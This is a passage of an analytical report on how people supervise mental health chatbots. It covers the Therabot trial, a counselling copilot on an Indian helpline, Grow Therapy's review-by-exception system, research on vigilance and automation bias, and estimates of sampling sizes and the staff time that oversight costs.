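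It is less clear who read the messages and how soon. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, personally monitored all messages, while Hepburn mentions a team of clinicians and researchers. None of these accounts gives the delay between a bad reply and its correction, which matters because someone may act on poor medical advice within hours.

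### What the trial can't show about Therabot alone

Nobody in the trial used Therabot without supervision, so the results reflect the combined effect of the chatbot and its staff. The 28 interventions, among some 26,000 replies, probably contributed little to the average improvement in symptoms. But they may have mattered a great deal to safety, because one bad reply can do more harm than thousands of ordinary ones do good. The trial can't show what would have happened to the people staff contacted if nobody had been reading the messages.

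Nor does it show how many bad replies staff missed, and none of the accounts describes a second reader who checked the first. Jacobson told Dartmouth that, in tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice. Up to a tenth may therefore have fallen short, a far higher rate than 13 in 26,000. The versions and the standards differ, but the gap suggests that staff contacted participants about unacceptable replies and let mediocre ones pass.

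The rate of interventions could be higher or lower in an ordinary service. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, and any of them might use a public app. But Therabot ran on open models from 2023, and a newer model might need fewer corrections.

Even the symptom results have limits, because the trial was not blinded and about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who was not involved in the trial, pointed out that comparison with a waiting list can't show whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have helped as much. Jacobson considered the comparison reasonable because most people with these conditions get no treatment, though he hopes to test Therabot against human therapists.

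Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, said when the results came out that no generative chatbot was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) also warns that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight. Jacobson told the student newspaper The Dartmouth that the results don't carry over to other companies' products (*Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025).

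A trial could measure the value of supervision by giving everyone the same chatbot and assigning supervision at random. An ethics board would probably not allow a trial to leave one group unmonitored, but it might accept a design in which staff read every conversation in both groups, step in whenever there is danger, and correct less serious mistakes in only one group.

### A copilot on an Indian crisis line

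A free WhatsApp helpline in India has one of the largest deployments of a counselling copilot. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) followed the tool for seven months from its launch in March 2025. Counsellors could request a draft at any point, and it appeared in a separate panel.

In that time, 108 counsellors using the copilot sent 94,209 messages. Pham and colleagues compared each message with the copilot's draft and found that counsellors had substantially edited the draft in 27,778 cases, or 29.5%. They excluded the other 70.5% from the analysis of edits. That group combines drafts that counsellors rejected altogether with drafts that they sent almost unchanged, so 70.5% is not an acceptance rate. It would be very useful for helplines to publish the two figures separately, because a counsellor who discards a draft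 has clearly made a judgement, while one who sends it untouched may not have read it carefully.

Counsellors removed a question from 55% of the messages they edited and reworded one in about a quarter. They removed expressions of empathy from a third of these messages and added them to only 7.5%, even though empathetic phrasing was the benefit of the copilot that counsellors mentioned most often in their own words. The copilot may have helped counsellors who had forgotten to acknowledge a client's feelings, but expressed empathy too often for the others. A language model sorted these edits into categories, and the researchers checked only a sample of its work.

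Of the 56 counsellors who answered the survey, 98.2% found the copilot helpful, 80.4% said it made them more efficient, and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. In interviews, some said it had flagged things they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband from her story. However, the survey went only to counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it left out anyone who stopped using it sooner.

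The 80.4% figure is the share of counsellors who believed they were more efficient with the copilot. It doesn't measure how much time they saved, because nobody timed them, and people can be wrong about how much time a tool saves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but timing showed that they had taken 19% longer. Counselling is a different task, and the copilot may well have saved time.

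Counsellors disagreed about how much the copilot helped in the most serious conversations. In answers to an open question, 19.6% named suicide and self-harm as the cases where it helped most, and 14.3% as the cases where it helped least. Only 45% of counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that it helped them keep clients safe, compared with six of the seven who had more than three years. One new counsellor said that in a high-risk case she could write a better reply herself in the time the copilot took to produce one.

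Nearly 70% of the counsellors surveyed agreed that the copilot had improved their skills, but 55% of the 20 interviewees raised the possibility of losing skills. One feared being unprepared for phone calls, where they would have no draft. Authenticity came up in 90% of interviews, and one counsellor said, "They're still not my sentences."

Pham and colleagues did not measure whether clients felt better, stayed in the conversation or were safer afterwards. They cite earlier research at the same helpline in which the copilot improved the quality of counselling on 23 measures. This is encouraging, but a well-written reply does not always help the client.

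### Watching for something rare

Both kinds of review rely on the reviewer recognising a bad reply. The classic experiment on this problem is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which grew out of concern that British radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock face one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened only 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two hours.

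Attention may decline more slowly when reading conversations than when watching a pointer, because conversations are more interesting and a bad reply stays on the screen instead of vanishing after a second. However, anyone looking at the pointer will recognise a double jump, whereas someone reading a polite, fluent reply may not notice that it is wrong.

Even people who are not tired miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, because they become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects in images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

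Professionals make the same mistake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast screening service over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images in a separate batch, where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

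### A week of reading

In the Therabot trial, one reply in 2,000 was corrected, which makes bad replies rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. At that rate, a reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each reply and reads for 30 hours a week would see 7,200 replies a week, three or four of them bad. A six-hour shift would cover 1,440 replies, and about half of all shifts would contain no bad replies.

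If the reviewer catches 70% of bad replies, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, about one a week gets through. At the same rate, staff in the Therabot trial would have missed five or six bad replies in addition to the 13 they corrected, which is still far better than correcting none.

The reviewer will also object to some good replies. If this happens with only one in 200, there would be 36 mistaken objections a week and two or three correct ones, so over 90% of objections would be mistaken. If replies need approval before sending, each mistaken objection delays a harmless reply. If the service contacts users afterwards, it may lead to a phone call that puzzles the user. A manager seeing this may tell the reviewer to object less often, and more bad replies would then get through.

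Reviewers are also more likely to find the kinds of mistake they are told to look for. *Safety and User Experience* reports that, after a trial of a generative version of the Woebot chatbot, researchers reviewed all the text it had generated and found no failures of the safeguards they had defined in advance. But the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues records four instances of undesired behaviour in Woebot's trial, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking. None led to serious harm, but a checklist of predefined failures would have missed them.

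### Accepting what the machine proposes

Even an alert reviewer may agree with the chatbot too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same problems. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

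Training reduces the effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram and told them it came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 45%.

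A chatbot reply can mislead a reviewer in a similar way because it contains an interpretation of the user's message. If the reviewer first sees the student's remark about her parents next to a sympathetic reply about sleep, tiredness will seem the natural explanation. A reviewer who saw the remark alone might have considered other explanations.

None of these experiments tested people who supervise mental health chatbots. A counsellor with a copilot has some protection, because they have been in the conversation from the beginning and have probably formed an opinion before asking for a draft. Someone who approves replies across several conversations may have read only the last few lines of each.

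### Losing the skill

Deskilling is a slower problem. Reviewers who seldom write replies themselves may lose the ability, or never acquire it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) switched off parts of the automation in a Boeing 747 simulator and watched 16 airline pilots fly. The pilots could still handle the controls mostly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument.

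If counsellors are like pilots, their phrasing would suffer less than their ability to work out what a client means and decide what to ask next. A supervisor needs that ability to take over from a failing chatbot.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use an AI system that highlights possible growths. In examinations without the system, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

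So far, the only evidence on whether the copilot improves counsellors' skills is their own opinion. Counsellors on the Indian helpline rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that it had. The average was highest, at 3.90, among those with less than six months' experience and lowest, at 3.57, among those with more than three years. The newcomers may have had the most to learn, or they may have mistaken the copilot's fluency for their own. Pham and colleagues did not test anyone without the tool, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

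### People and AI together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people outperformed the AI system, combining the two tended to produce better results than either alone. When the AI system was better, people tended to make its results worse, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong moments. Combinations also did worse at making decisions, such as whether a review is fake, than at creating something, such as a text or an image. A reviewer who approves or stops a reply is making a decision, while drafting replies with a copilot is a creation task.

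This is a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves a chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether it does in mental health. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creating something. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI. They also measured average performance, while a mental health service needs reviewers mainly to catch the few replies that could do serious harm. A reviewer who slightly worsens the typical reply but stops one dangerous message a month may still be worth having. Nobody has established whether a counsellor or a chatbot, working alone, does better with the people who use these services.

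### Which remedies work

Planted errors are the most promising remedy. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was a test. A chatbot service could do the same with bad replies, as long as users never receive them. The reviewer in the example sees three or four bad replies a week, so encountering a hundred would take about half a year. With 20 planted each week, the service could collect a hundred tests in five weeks. If the reviewer caught 70 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%.

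Planted errors also make bad replies more common, at about one in 300 instead of one in 2,000. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people to keep finding rare ones. But the practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so reviewers who have just had it will probably stop more good replies as well. The planted errors also have to resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

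Short shifts help with fatigue. Mackworth found that when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. A service would need twice as many reviewers to do this, unless they spent the other half-hour on something useful, such as talking with users, which would also keep their skills in practice. But a conversation with someone in crisis doesn't end on schedule, so a colleague has to be ready to take over the reading. Shorter shifts also do not change how rare bad replies are.

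Automation bias calls for a different remedy, such as asking for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the chatbot's reply. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with other designs that make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. People followed bad advice less often with these designs, but they liked the most effective ones least.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the system afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This is a reason for caution, because committing to an opinion seems to make people resist good advice as well as bad.

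In a chatbot service, the reviewer would only need to read the user's message and mark it "no concern", "unclear" or "possible risk" before the draft appears, rather than write a whole reply. A reviewer who had just marked the student's remark "unclear" would find it harder to approve a reply about sleep. At five seconds each, these choices would add ten hours to a week of 7,200 replies. Asking for them only on ambiguous messages would take much less time, but a detector would then have to identify those messages.

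For copilots, Pham and colleagues suggest limiting how often a counsellor can request a draft, or replacing full drafts with smaller suggestions. Some evidence supports the second idea. In a randomised trial with 300 people, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023, *Human–AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*) gave some volunteers suggested changes to replies they had already written. Those volunteers' replies scored 19.6% higher for empathy. Having to think of a reply first guards against automation bias and probably helps volunteers keep their skill.

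### Why keep a person in every conversation

Some clients want a human counsellor. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied this on the same Indian helpline in *"Are you an AI?"*. Pham and colleagues report that clients suspected they were talking to an AI in 1.5% of conversations in which the counsellor had used no AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of the clients who suspected this, 21.5% said they would prefer a human.

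Multiplying 1.5% by 21.5% gives about three conversations in a thousand. This may be an undercount, because nobody had asked these clients for their preference and others may have felt the same without mentioning it. The clients had contacted a helpline that promised human counsellors, and people who choose a chatbot may feel differently. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, they were split over whether a chatbot should immediately connect someone with suicidal thoughts to a person.

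It's also doubtful whether a copilot gives these clients what they want. If a counsellor sends a draft unchanged, the client is reading an AI system's words under a person's name. In interviews, 70% of the counsellors said they used the copilot less after clients questioned whether they were human. A helpline could tell clients in advance that its counsellors sometimes use AI drafts. Some clients would object, but they would not have to infer it from how the messages are written.

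A stronger argument for full supervision is that a service can't know how often a new chatbot makes mistakes until somebody reads what it writes. The Therabot team could count its corrections only because staff had supervised every reply. A detector would have found only the mistakes its designers had anticipated. Olisaeloka and colleagues think that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale, but that objection is weaker if staff review only the first few thousand conversations, or those that follow each change to the underlying model. Such a review would have been useful when Cass added the feature to Tessa.

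For users, the usual objection is privacy. Many people turn to a chatbot because nobody will judge them, and a human reader takes that away. In the Therabot trial, staff read everything, yet participants rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist, and Jacobson told Hepburn that they felt able to let their guard down. This offers some reassurance, but the participants had volunteered for a study and there was no unsupervised group to compare them with.

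Pham and colleagues argue that crisis counselling may always need a person in the conversation, because clients' trust depends on it. They still propose letting clients who are comfortable with an AI counsellor use one, with a human available if needed, and sending those who want a person to a human counsellor. The human counsellors would then have fewer clients, so they could use AI tools designed to keep them engaged and skilled, even if those tools saved less time. The student might choose the chatbot at one in the morning and want a person twenty minutes later, so the service would have to let her switch.

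## Reviewing only flagged and sampled conversations

Under review by exception, most conversations end without anyone reading them. If the student writes only about sleep and revision, a program scores her conversation and probably no one reads it. A person reads a conversation only if the program flags it, its score is doubtful, or it falls into a random sample. This takes far less human time than reading every reply, but it means trusting software to choose what people read.

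### From the score to the correction

A program separate from the chatbot scores every conversation for risk, and often for the quality of the chatbot's replies. If it finds a serious risk, the service acts at once, for example by showing a helpline number or alerting a clinician. Conversations with doubtful scores go into a queue, and reviewers read them hours or days later. Reviewers also read a random sample of the conversations the program did not flag. When they find a pattern of mistakes, the designers change a threshold or the chatbot's instructions and check whether the change helped.

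The student's message about suicide would trigger immediate action. If she had stopped after the remark about her parents, her conversation might have waited in the queue until a reviewer read it the next morning.

The scores need checking too, because a program can be consistently wrong. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested a language-model judge that gave the same verdict each time the researchers repeated a run. Of 65 chatbot replies that already contained a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, the judge marked 55 as needing one. When the researchers prompted the same model to check only whether a recognised resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. A service using the original judge would have filled its queue with good replies, and repeating the runs would not have revealed the problem.

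### Why reviewers need a random sample

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations learn how often the detector raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses someone. The following results are for two hypothetical services.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flags that reviewers confirm | 60 | 60 |
| Cases the detector missed | 5 | 60 |
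| Sensitivity | 92% | 50% |

Staff who read only the flagged conversations would see the same thing at both services. If they also read a random 1,000 of the 9,900 unflagged conversations, they would probably find no missed cases at service A and about six at service B, where the chance of finding none would be well under 1%. A sample of this size would therefore be enough to show that service B's detector is poor.

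User complaints are not a substitute for reviewing sampled conversations. Someone who gets a suicide helpline number after describing a bad day may well complain, while someone whose hint at suicidal thoughts went unnoticed may just close the app. If designers hear mostly about false alarms, they will tend to raise the threshold for flagging. Each increase reduces false alarms but adds missed cases that nobody sees, so the service appears to improve.

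### Grow Therapy's coach

The fullest account of this kind of review in a live service comes from Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that these clinicians' clients use between therapy sessions. Clients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months.

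Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which limit it to helping clients reflect and practise skills between sessions. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through traumatic memories or handle a crisis. In these cases it sends the client to their therapist or another source of help. The limits also make review easier, because a reviewer can mark any diagnosis as a mistake without judging whether it is correct.

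Before Grow releases a new version of the coach, it tests it on simulated clients, including one who asks about anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are misusing a prescribed medicine. Other tests check that the safety system does not escalate low-risk conversations. If the new version passes, Grow gives it to some clients and compares the results with those of the current version.

Two language models process each message at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. For a lesser concern, the system responds with questions about the client's safety and suggestions for where to get help. For a serious concern, it pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's therapist through Grow's online portal.

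After a pause, the therapist decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations with the coach and disable the coach for one client or all of them. More than half of the therapists in the network have at least one client who uses it.

This arrangement gives the decision to someone who knows the client. But a client who is hiding something from their therapist has a reason to hide it from the coach too. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that a client who loses access could switch to a general-purpose chatbot. They say clients usually see the benefit of a supervised tool, but offer no data on how many switch.

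Another language model rates every conversation for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations. They start with safety events and are more likely to read conversations that have low ratings or are unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which Grow uses to calibrate the system.

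### Two mistakes that reviewers found

Grow's reviewers noticed that the safety system was interrupting clients who described panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources they didn't need. This could worsen the panic, since someone whose heart is already racing may take the sudden appearance of a crisis line as proof that they are in danger. Grow changed the threshold, and Scult and colleagues report that later evaluation confirmed that the system made fewer unnecessary interruptions and still detected genuine concerns.

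The paper gives no figures for either claim. The one about detection is harder to establish because missed cases are rare and hard to find, but a service can test it fairly cheaply. Raising a threshold can only remove flags, so the service can run the old and new settings on the same stored conversations and have clinicians read each one that loses its flag. The paper does not report whether Grow did this.

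The coach's other mistake was agreeing too readily with what clients said about other people. Its memory held so much of the earlier conversation that it gradually adopted the client's point of view. Grow shortened the history available to the model, and the coach's ratings for this problem improved. A crisis detector would probably have missed the problem, because the messages might not look dangerous. Someone approving replies one at a time might also have missed it, since each reply could seem kind and reasonable.

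### What Grow's account leaves out

Scult and colleagues report that reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations with low automated ratings as in the others. Reviewing the low-rated conversations is therefore a good use of reviewers' time, but it may still miss most of the poor ones. The paper doesn't report what share of conversations received low ratings. If it were 10%, then at that ratio the low-rated group would contain only about 31% of the poor conversations.

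Clinicians were less likely to consider a low-rated conversation a problem if the safety system had already intervened. Scult and colleagues think this suggests the system had put the conversation back on course. They may be right, but reviewers may also have judged these conversations more leniently if they could see that the system had acted. The paper doesn't report whether they could.

The paper also omits the figures that would be most useful to another service:

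- how often the safety system alerts a therapist
- how quickly therapists respond
- how many serious cases the system misses
- how many hours the reviewers work

Nobody outside Grow can judge how safe the system is without knowing how many cases it misses. Grow already reads a random sample of conversations, so it could publish an upper bound on its failure rate, as Stamatis and colleagues did for Ash.

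The paper reports that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations. However, the rating was automated, and people often end a conversation politely whether or not it helped.

Three of the five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is working with it on other research. An outside firm tested the coach's security, including on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, but the paper describes no independent check of the clinical reviews. The paper's description of the system is useful to other services, but its claims that the system works well need outside evidence.

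### Clare, Emohaa and Limbic Care

Most chatbots in the research literature have had less supervision than Grow's coach. Olisaeloka and colleagues list only seven of their 21 chatbots as having any continuing human oversight, and one of these, ComPeer, is included only because researchers stayed in contact with participants. Just two of the 21 studies formally monitored harmful events, and none defined what would count as one. Harm to users could therefore have gone unrecorded in most of the studies.

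Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that services use software to pick out conversations for people to review. Of the chatbots, Clare (Clare R in the review), Emohaa and Limbic Care come closest to this.

| Chatbot | Response to signs of suicide risk | People who read conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clare | Gives helpline numbers and blocks further use | Moderators, and two researchers during a study |
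| Emohaa | Gives contact details for professional help | The research team during a trial |
| Limbic Care | Directs the user to crisis support | The company's research team |

The designers of Clare, a voice and text chatbot from a Berlin company, deliberately made its software flag too much. This is a sensible way to catch more people at risk, but a mistaken flag for suicide risk also blocks the user. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) report in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* that human moderators review the flags, but they do not report how soon a moderator would lift a block.

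A follow-up study added a check for any cases the software missed. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, report that two researchers reviewed anonymised transcripts twice a week, though no clinician monitored conversations as they happened. The software detected no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the researchers found no reply that required them to follow up with a participant.

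The software may have missed some cases. The study had 348 active users, many of whom had more than one conversation. In the Ash sample, about 1% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, the chance of finding none in even 348 conversations is only about 3%. Clare's users may have been at lower risk, since they knew that it was not a crisis service and the analysis excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts. But the study did not measure how many cases the software missed or how many false alarms it raised.

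The review describes human moderators who monitored conversations with Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, and read flagged content. The original trial report, *A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), doesn't mention moderators. It describes researchers who checked by hand every three days whether participants were using the chatbot as instructed, and who analysed conversations to monitor its performance. In the first check, they found that three of 34 participants had sent the same message repeatedly to meet their quota. This monitoring was mainly meant to protect the quality of the data. Sixteen people whose questionnaires suggested a risk of suicide didn't take part because the researchers had already referred them for professional help.

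Limbic Care helps patients with exercises between sessions of group therapy in Britain's National Health Service. The review says clinicians monitored its conversations for harmful replies. But *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) says that machine-learning programs and the company's own research team did the monitoring. The therapists ran the groups and assigned the exercises. They could have noticed at the next session that a patient was getting worse, but this is different from reading what the chatbot had written.

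Of the 244 patients in that study, 150 chose the app and 94 used worksheets. The app users' dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. However, people who choose an extra tool may already be more motivated. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 540 people to use the app or a digital workbook without a therapist. The app group spent 3.8 times as long on the material, but their symptoms improved no more than the workbook group's. The app may work better alongside a therapist, or the patients in the first study may have done better for other reasons. Neither study compared the app with and without monitoring, so neither measured what the monitoring contributed.

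### How many conversations to read

Suppose a service wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its chatbot fails someone in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. By the rule of three, reviewers have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations to read without finding a failure | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
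| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

One reviewer reading for 30 hours a week would take about 83 weeks to finish the last row. By then the company would probably have changed the chatbot, and results from the old version might not apply to the new one. Ten reviewers would take about eight weeks.

If one conversation in 100 involves someone at risk, a target of one failure in every 10,000 conversations still means failing 1% of the people who need help. Over the 352,649 conversations Grow reported, that would be about 35 failures.

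A service that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, reviewers would still have a 78% chance of finding at least one failure among 30,000 conversations. If they found exactly one, they would need to review about 47,000 conversations in total to support the same claim.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 70%, the share of rare cancers that radiologists caught, they would have to read about 43,000 conversations. Scult and colleagues prefer review by exception partly because people are poor at watching for rare mistakes. The queue of doubtful cases reduces this problem because mistakes are more common there, but failures in the random sample are as rare as under full supervision.

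A service could mix flagged and random conversations in one queue and hide each conversation's score until the reviewer has judged it. Reviewers would then see problems often enough to stay alert, and would be less likely to assume that an unflagged conversation is fine.

Sampling some conversations more heavily than others saves time as well. For example, reviewers might read half of the conversations with middling scores and 1% of those with low scores. Each missed case reviewers find in the first group represents about two, and each in the second represents about 100. This works well if risky conversations usually get at least a middling score. It helps less with people like the Ash user who wrote in a private code, because a conversation like that has a 1% chance of being read if it gets a low score.

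Few services will be able to afford to review the full 30,000 conversations. A sample of 3,000 is a reasonable minimum after a major change, since it takes 250 hours to review and is enough to detect any failure rate well above 1 in 1,000. The service should publish the result as an upper bound on the failure rate.

### If the therapist is asleep

Immediate action on a serious flag depends on how quickly the person who receives the alert responds. If the student wrote to Grow's coach about suicide at 1:20 a.m., the alert would probably wait in her therapist's portal until morning, just as the alert to her sister waited until morning under Trusted Contact. Until then, she would have the number of the 988 line but could no longer talk to the coach.

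Scult and colleagues don't mention a clinician on duty at night, a deadline for therapists to respond, or a second person who gets the alert if the first does not. A false alarm at night could also leave a client in the middle of a panic attack without the coach until the therapist woke up and restored it.

Having every therapist cover their own clients is also inefficient. Grow's coach had about 1,160 conversations a day. If 1% of them led to an alert, which is a guess because the paper gives no rate, there would be about 12 alerts a day. Spread over at least 12,500 therapists, that is roughly one alert per therapist every three years, so a therapist who received one might not remember what to do.

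One clinician on duty for the whole network could handle the same 12 alerts. At half an hour each, they would take about a quarter of the day, and covering every hour of the week would take about six people working 30 hours each. Two alerts would sometimes arrive together, so the service would need someone else on call. The clinician on duty would not know the student, but could contact her while she was still awake and leave a note for her therapist. The therapist could then make decisions the clinician couldn't, such as whether to see her that day.

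If a chatbot's users have no therapist, a duty team is the only one of these options available. An operator that can't pay for a duty team should make clear that nobody will read an alert before morning.

### When the harm has already happened

Reading finished conversations mainly benefits future users. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a chatbot that answers questions about the illness. Software flagged 212 of its 2,035 conversations. A reviewer read these and 12 more with negative user feedback, then passed 45 to two specialists. The specialists confirmed five critical failures. In three of these, the user had written explicitly about suicide and the chatbot had not escalated the conversation properly.

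Those three people had come to ask about Parkinson's disease, so even a chatbot that isn't meant for mental health needs a way to respond. The developers can use these failures to correct the chatbot, but the review came too late to change the replies these people received. The review also did not cover the other 1,811 conversations, so there may have been more than three such failures.

A late review can sometimes still help the user. If a reviewer finds on Tuesday that the chatbot mishandled a message from Monday night, a counsellor can contact the user, correct the advice and ask how they are. The service needs a way to reach the user and permission to do so. An anonymous app may have neither, and researchers who read anonymised transcripts, as in the Clare study, may not know whom to contact.

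Clare's researchers read transcripts twice a week, so three or four days could pass before anyone saw a bad reply. That is quick enough to notice that a coach is becoming too agreeable, although a client may already have ended a friendship with the coach's encouragement. It is much too slow for a possible suicide risk. Conversations that might involve suicide risk should have their own queue, which someone checks within the hour, day and night, while questions of tone and quality can wait for the weekly review. The student's remark about her parents belongs in the fast queue, even though most remarks like it will turn out to be about tiredness.

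## How supervision changes the efficiency gain

Staff spend time checking an urgent queue within the hour, reading a weekly sample and taking over difficult conversations. Subtracting that time from the time automation saves shows how much of the saving is left.

### A formula for human time

Human minutes per chatbot conversation =
(share flagged × review time)
\+ (share handed over × handling time)
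\+ (share sampled × audit time)
\+ (fixed minutes ÷ number of conversations)

Fixed minutes are those that don't grow with use, such as the time staff spend training reviewers or updating the detector. The same formula covers supervision of every conversation if the sampled share is 100% and the audit time is the time a supervisor spends on each conversation.

The inputs here are illustrative. A conversation takes 45 minutes, whether with a counsellor working alone or with the chatbot. The service hands over 1% of chatbot conversations, and each handover takes a counsellor another 45 minutes, which adds an average of 0.45 minutes of counsellor time per conversation. Under review by exception, the detector flags 1.74% of conversations, as in the earlier worked example at 1% prevalence. Staff spend ten minutes on each flagged conversation and on each conversation in a 1% sample. These inputs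 exclude fixed minutes, which come later.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Human minutes per conversation | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor alone | 45 | 45 | |
| One supervisor per chat | 45 + 0.45 | 45.5 | None |
| One supervisor for five chats | 9 + 0.45 | 9.5 | 79% |
| Someone reads every transcript in 4 minutes | 4 + 0.45 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Review by exception | 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.45 | 0.7 | 98% |
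| Handovers only, no supervision | 0.45 | 0.5 | 99% |

One-to-one supervision saves no staff time because the supervisor spends as long on the conversation as a counsellor would have. If chats lasted 15.8 minutes, the average on the Mental app, staff time would fall by 64%, but only because the conversations would be shorter, and counsellors could shorten theirs too.

Four minutes per transcript is probably optimistic. Therabot's users sent about 11 messages in 15 minutes, so a 45-minute chat at that pace would contain about 33 replies. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each would need just over eight minutes, and the saving would fall from 90% to 81%. This is still a large saving, but it assumes that a reviewer can work that fast all day without missing much.

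### Which inputs matter most

The efficiency gain depends most on whether a person reads every conversation or only a few. If someone reads them all, reading takes up nearly all the human time, and the detector's accuracy hardly affects the total. If each transcript took ten minutes to read instead of four, the total would more than double, to 10.5 minutes per conversation.

Under review by exception, the share of conversations handed over affects the efficiency gain most. The next table multiplies one share at a time by five and holds the others constant.

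| Change | Human minutes per conversation | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 98.4% |
| Sampled share rises from 1% to 5% | 1.12 | 97.5% |
| Flagged share rises from 1.74% to 8.7% | 1.42 | 96.8% |
| Handed-over share rises from 1% to 5% | 2.52 | 94.4% |

So cutting the random sample would save a service little time, and the sample is its only way of finding out what the detector misses. Counsellors' idle time has a larger effect. If counsellors are idle for 40% of their shift, as in the earlier staffing example with ten counsellors, each 45-minute handover uses 75 minutes of duty time, and the total rises to about one minute per conversation.

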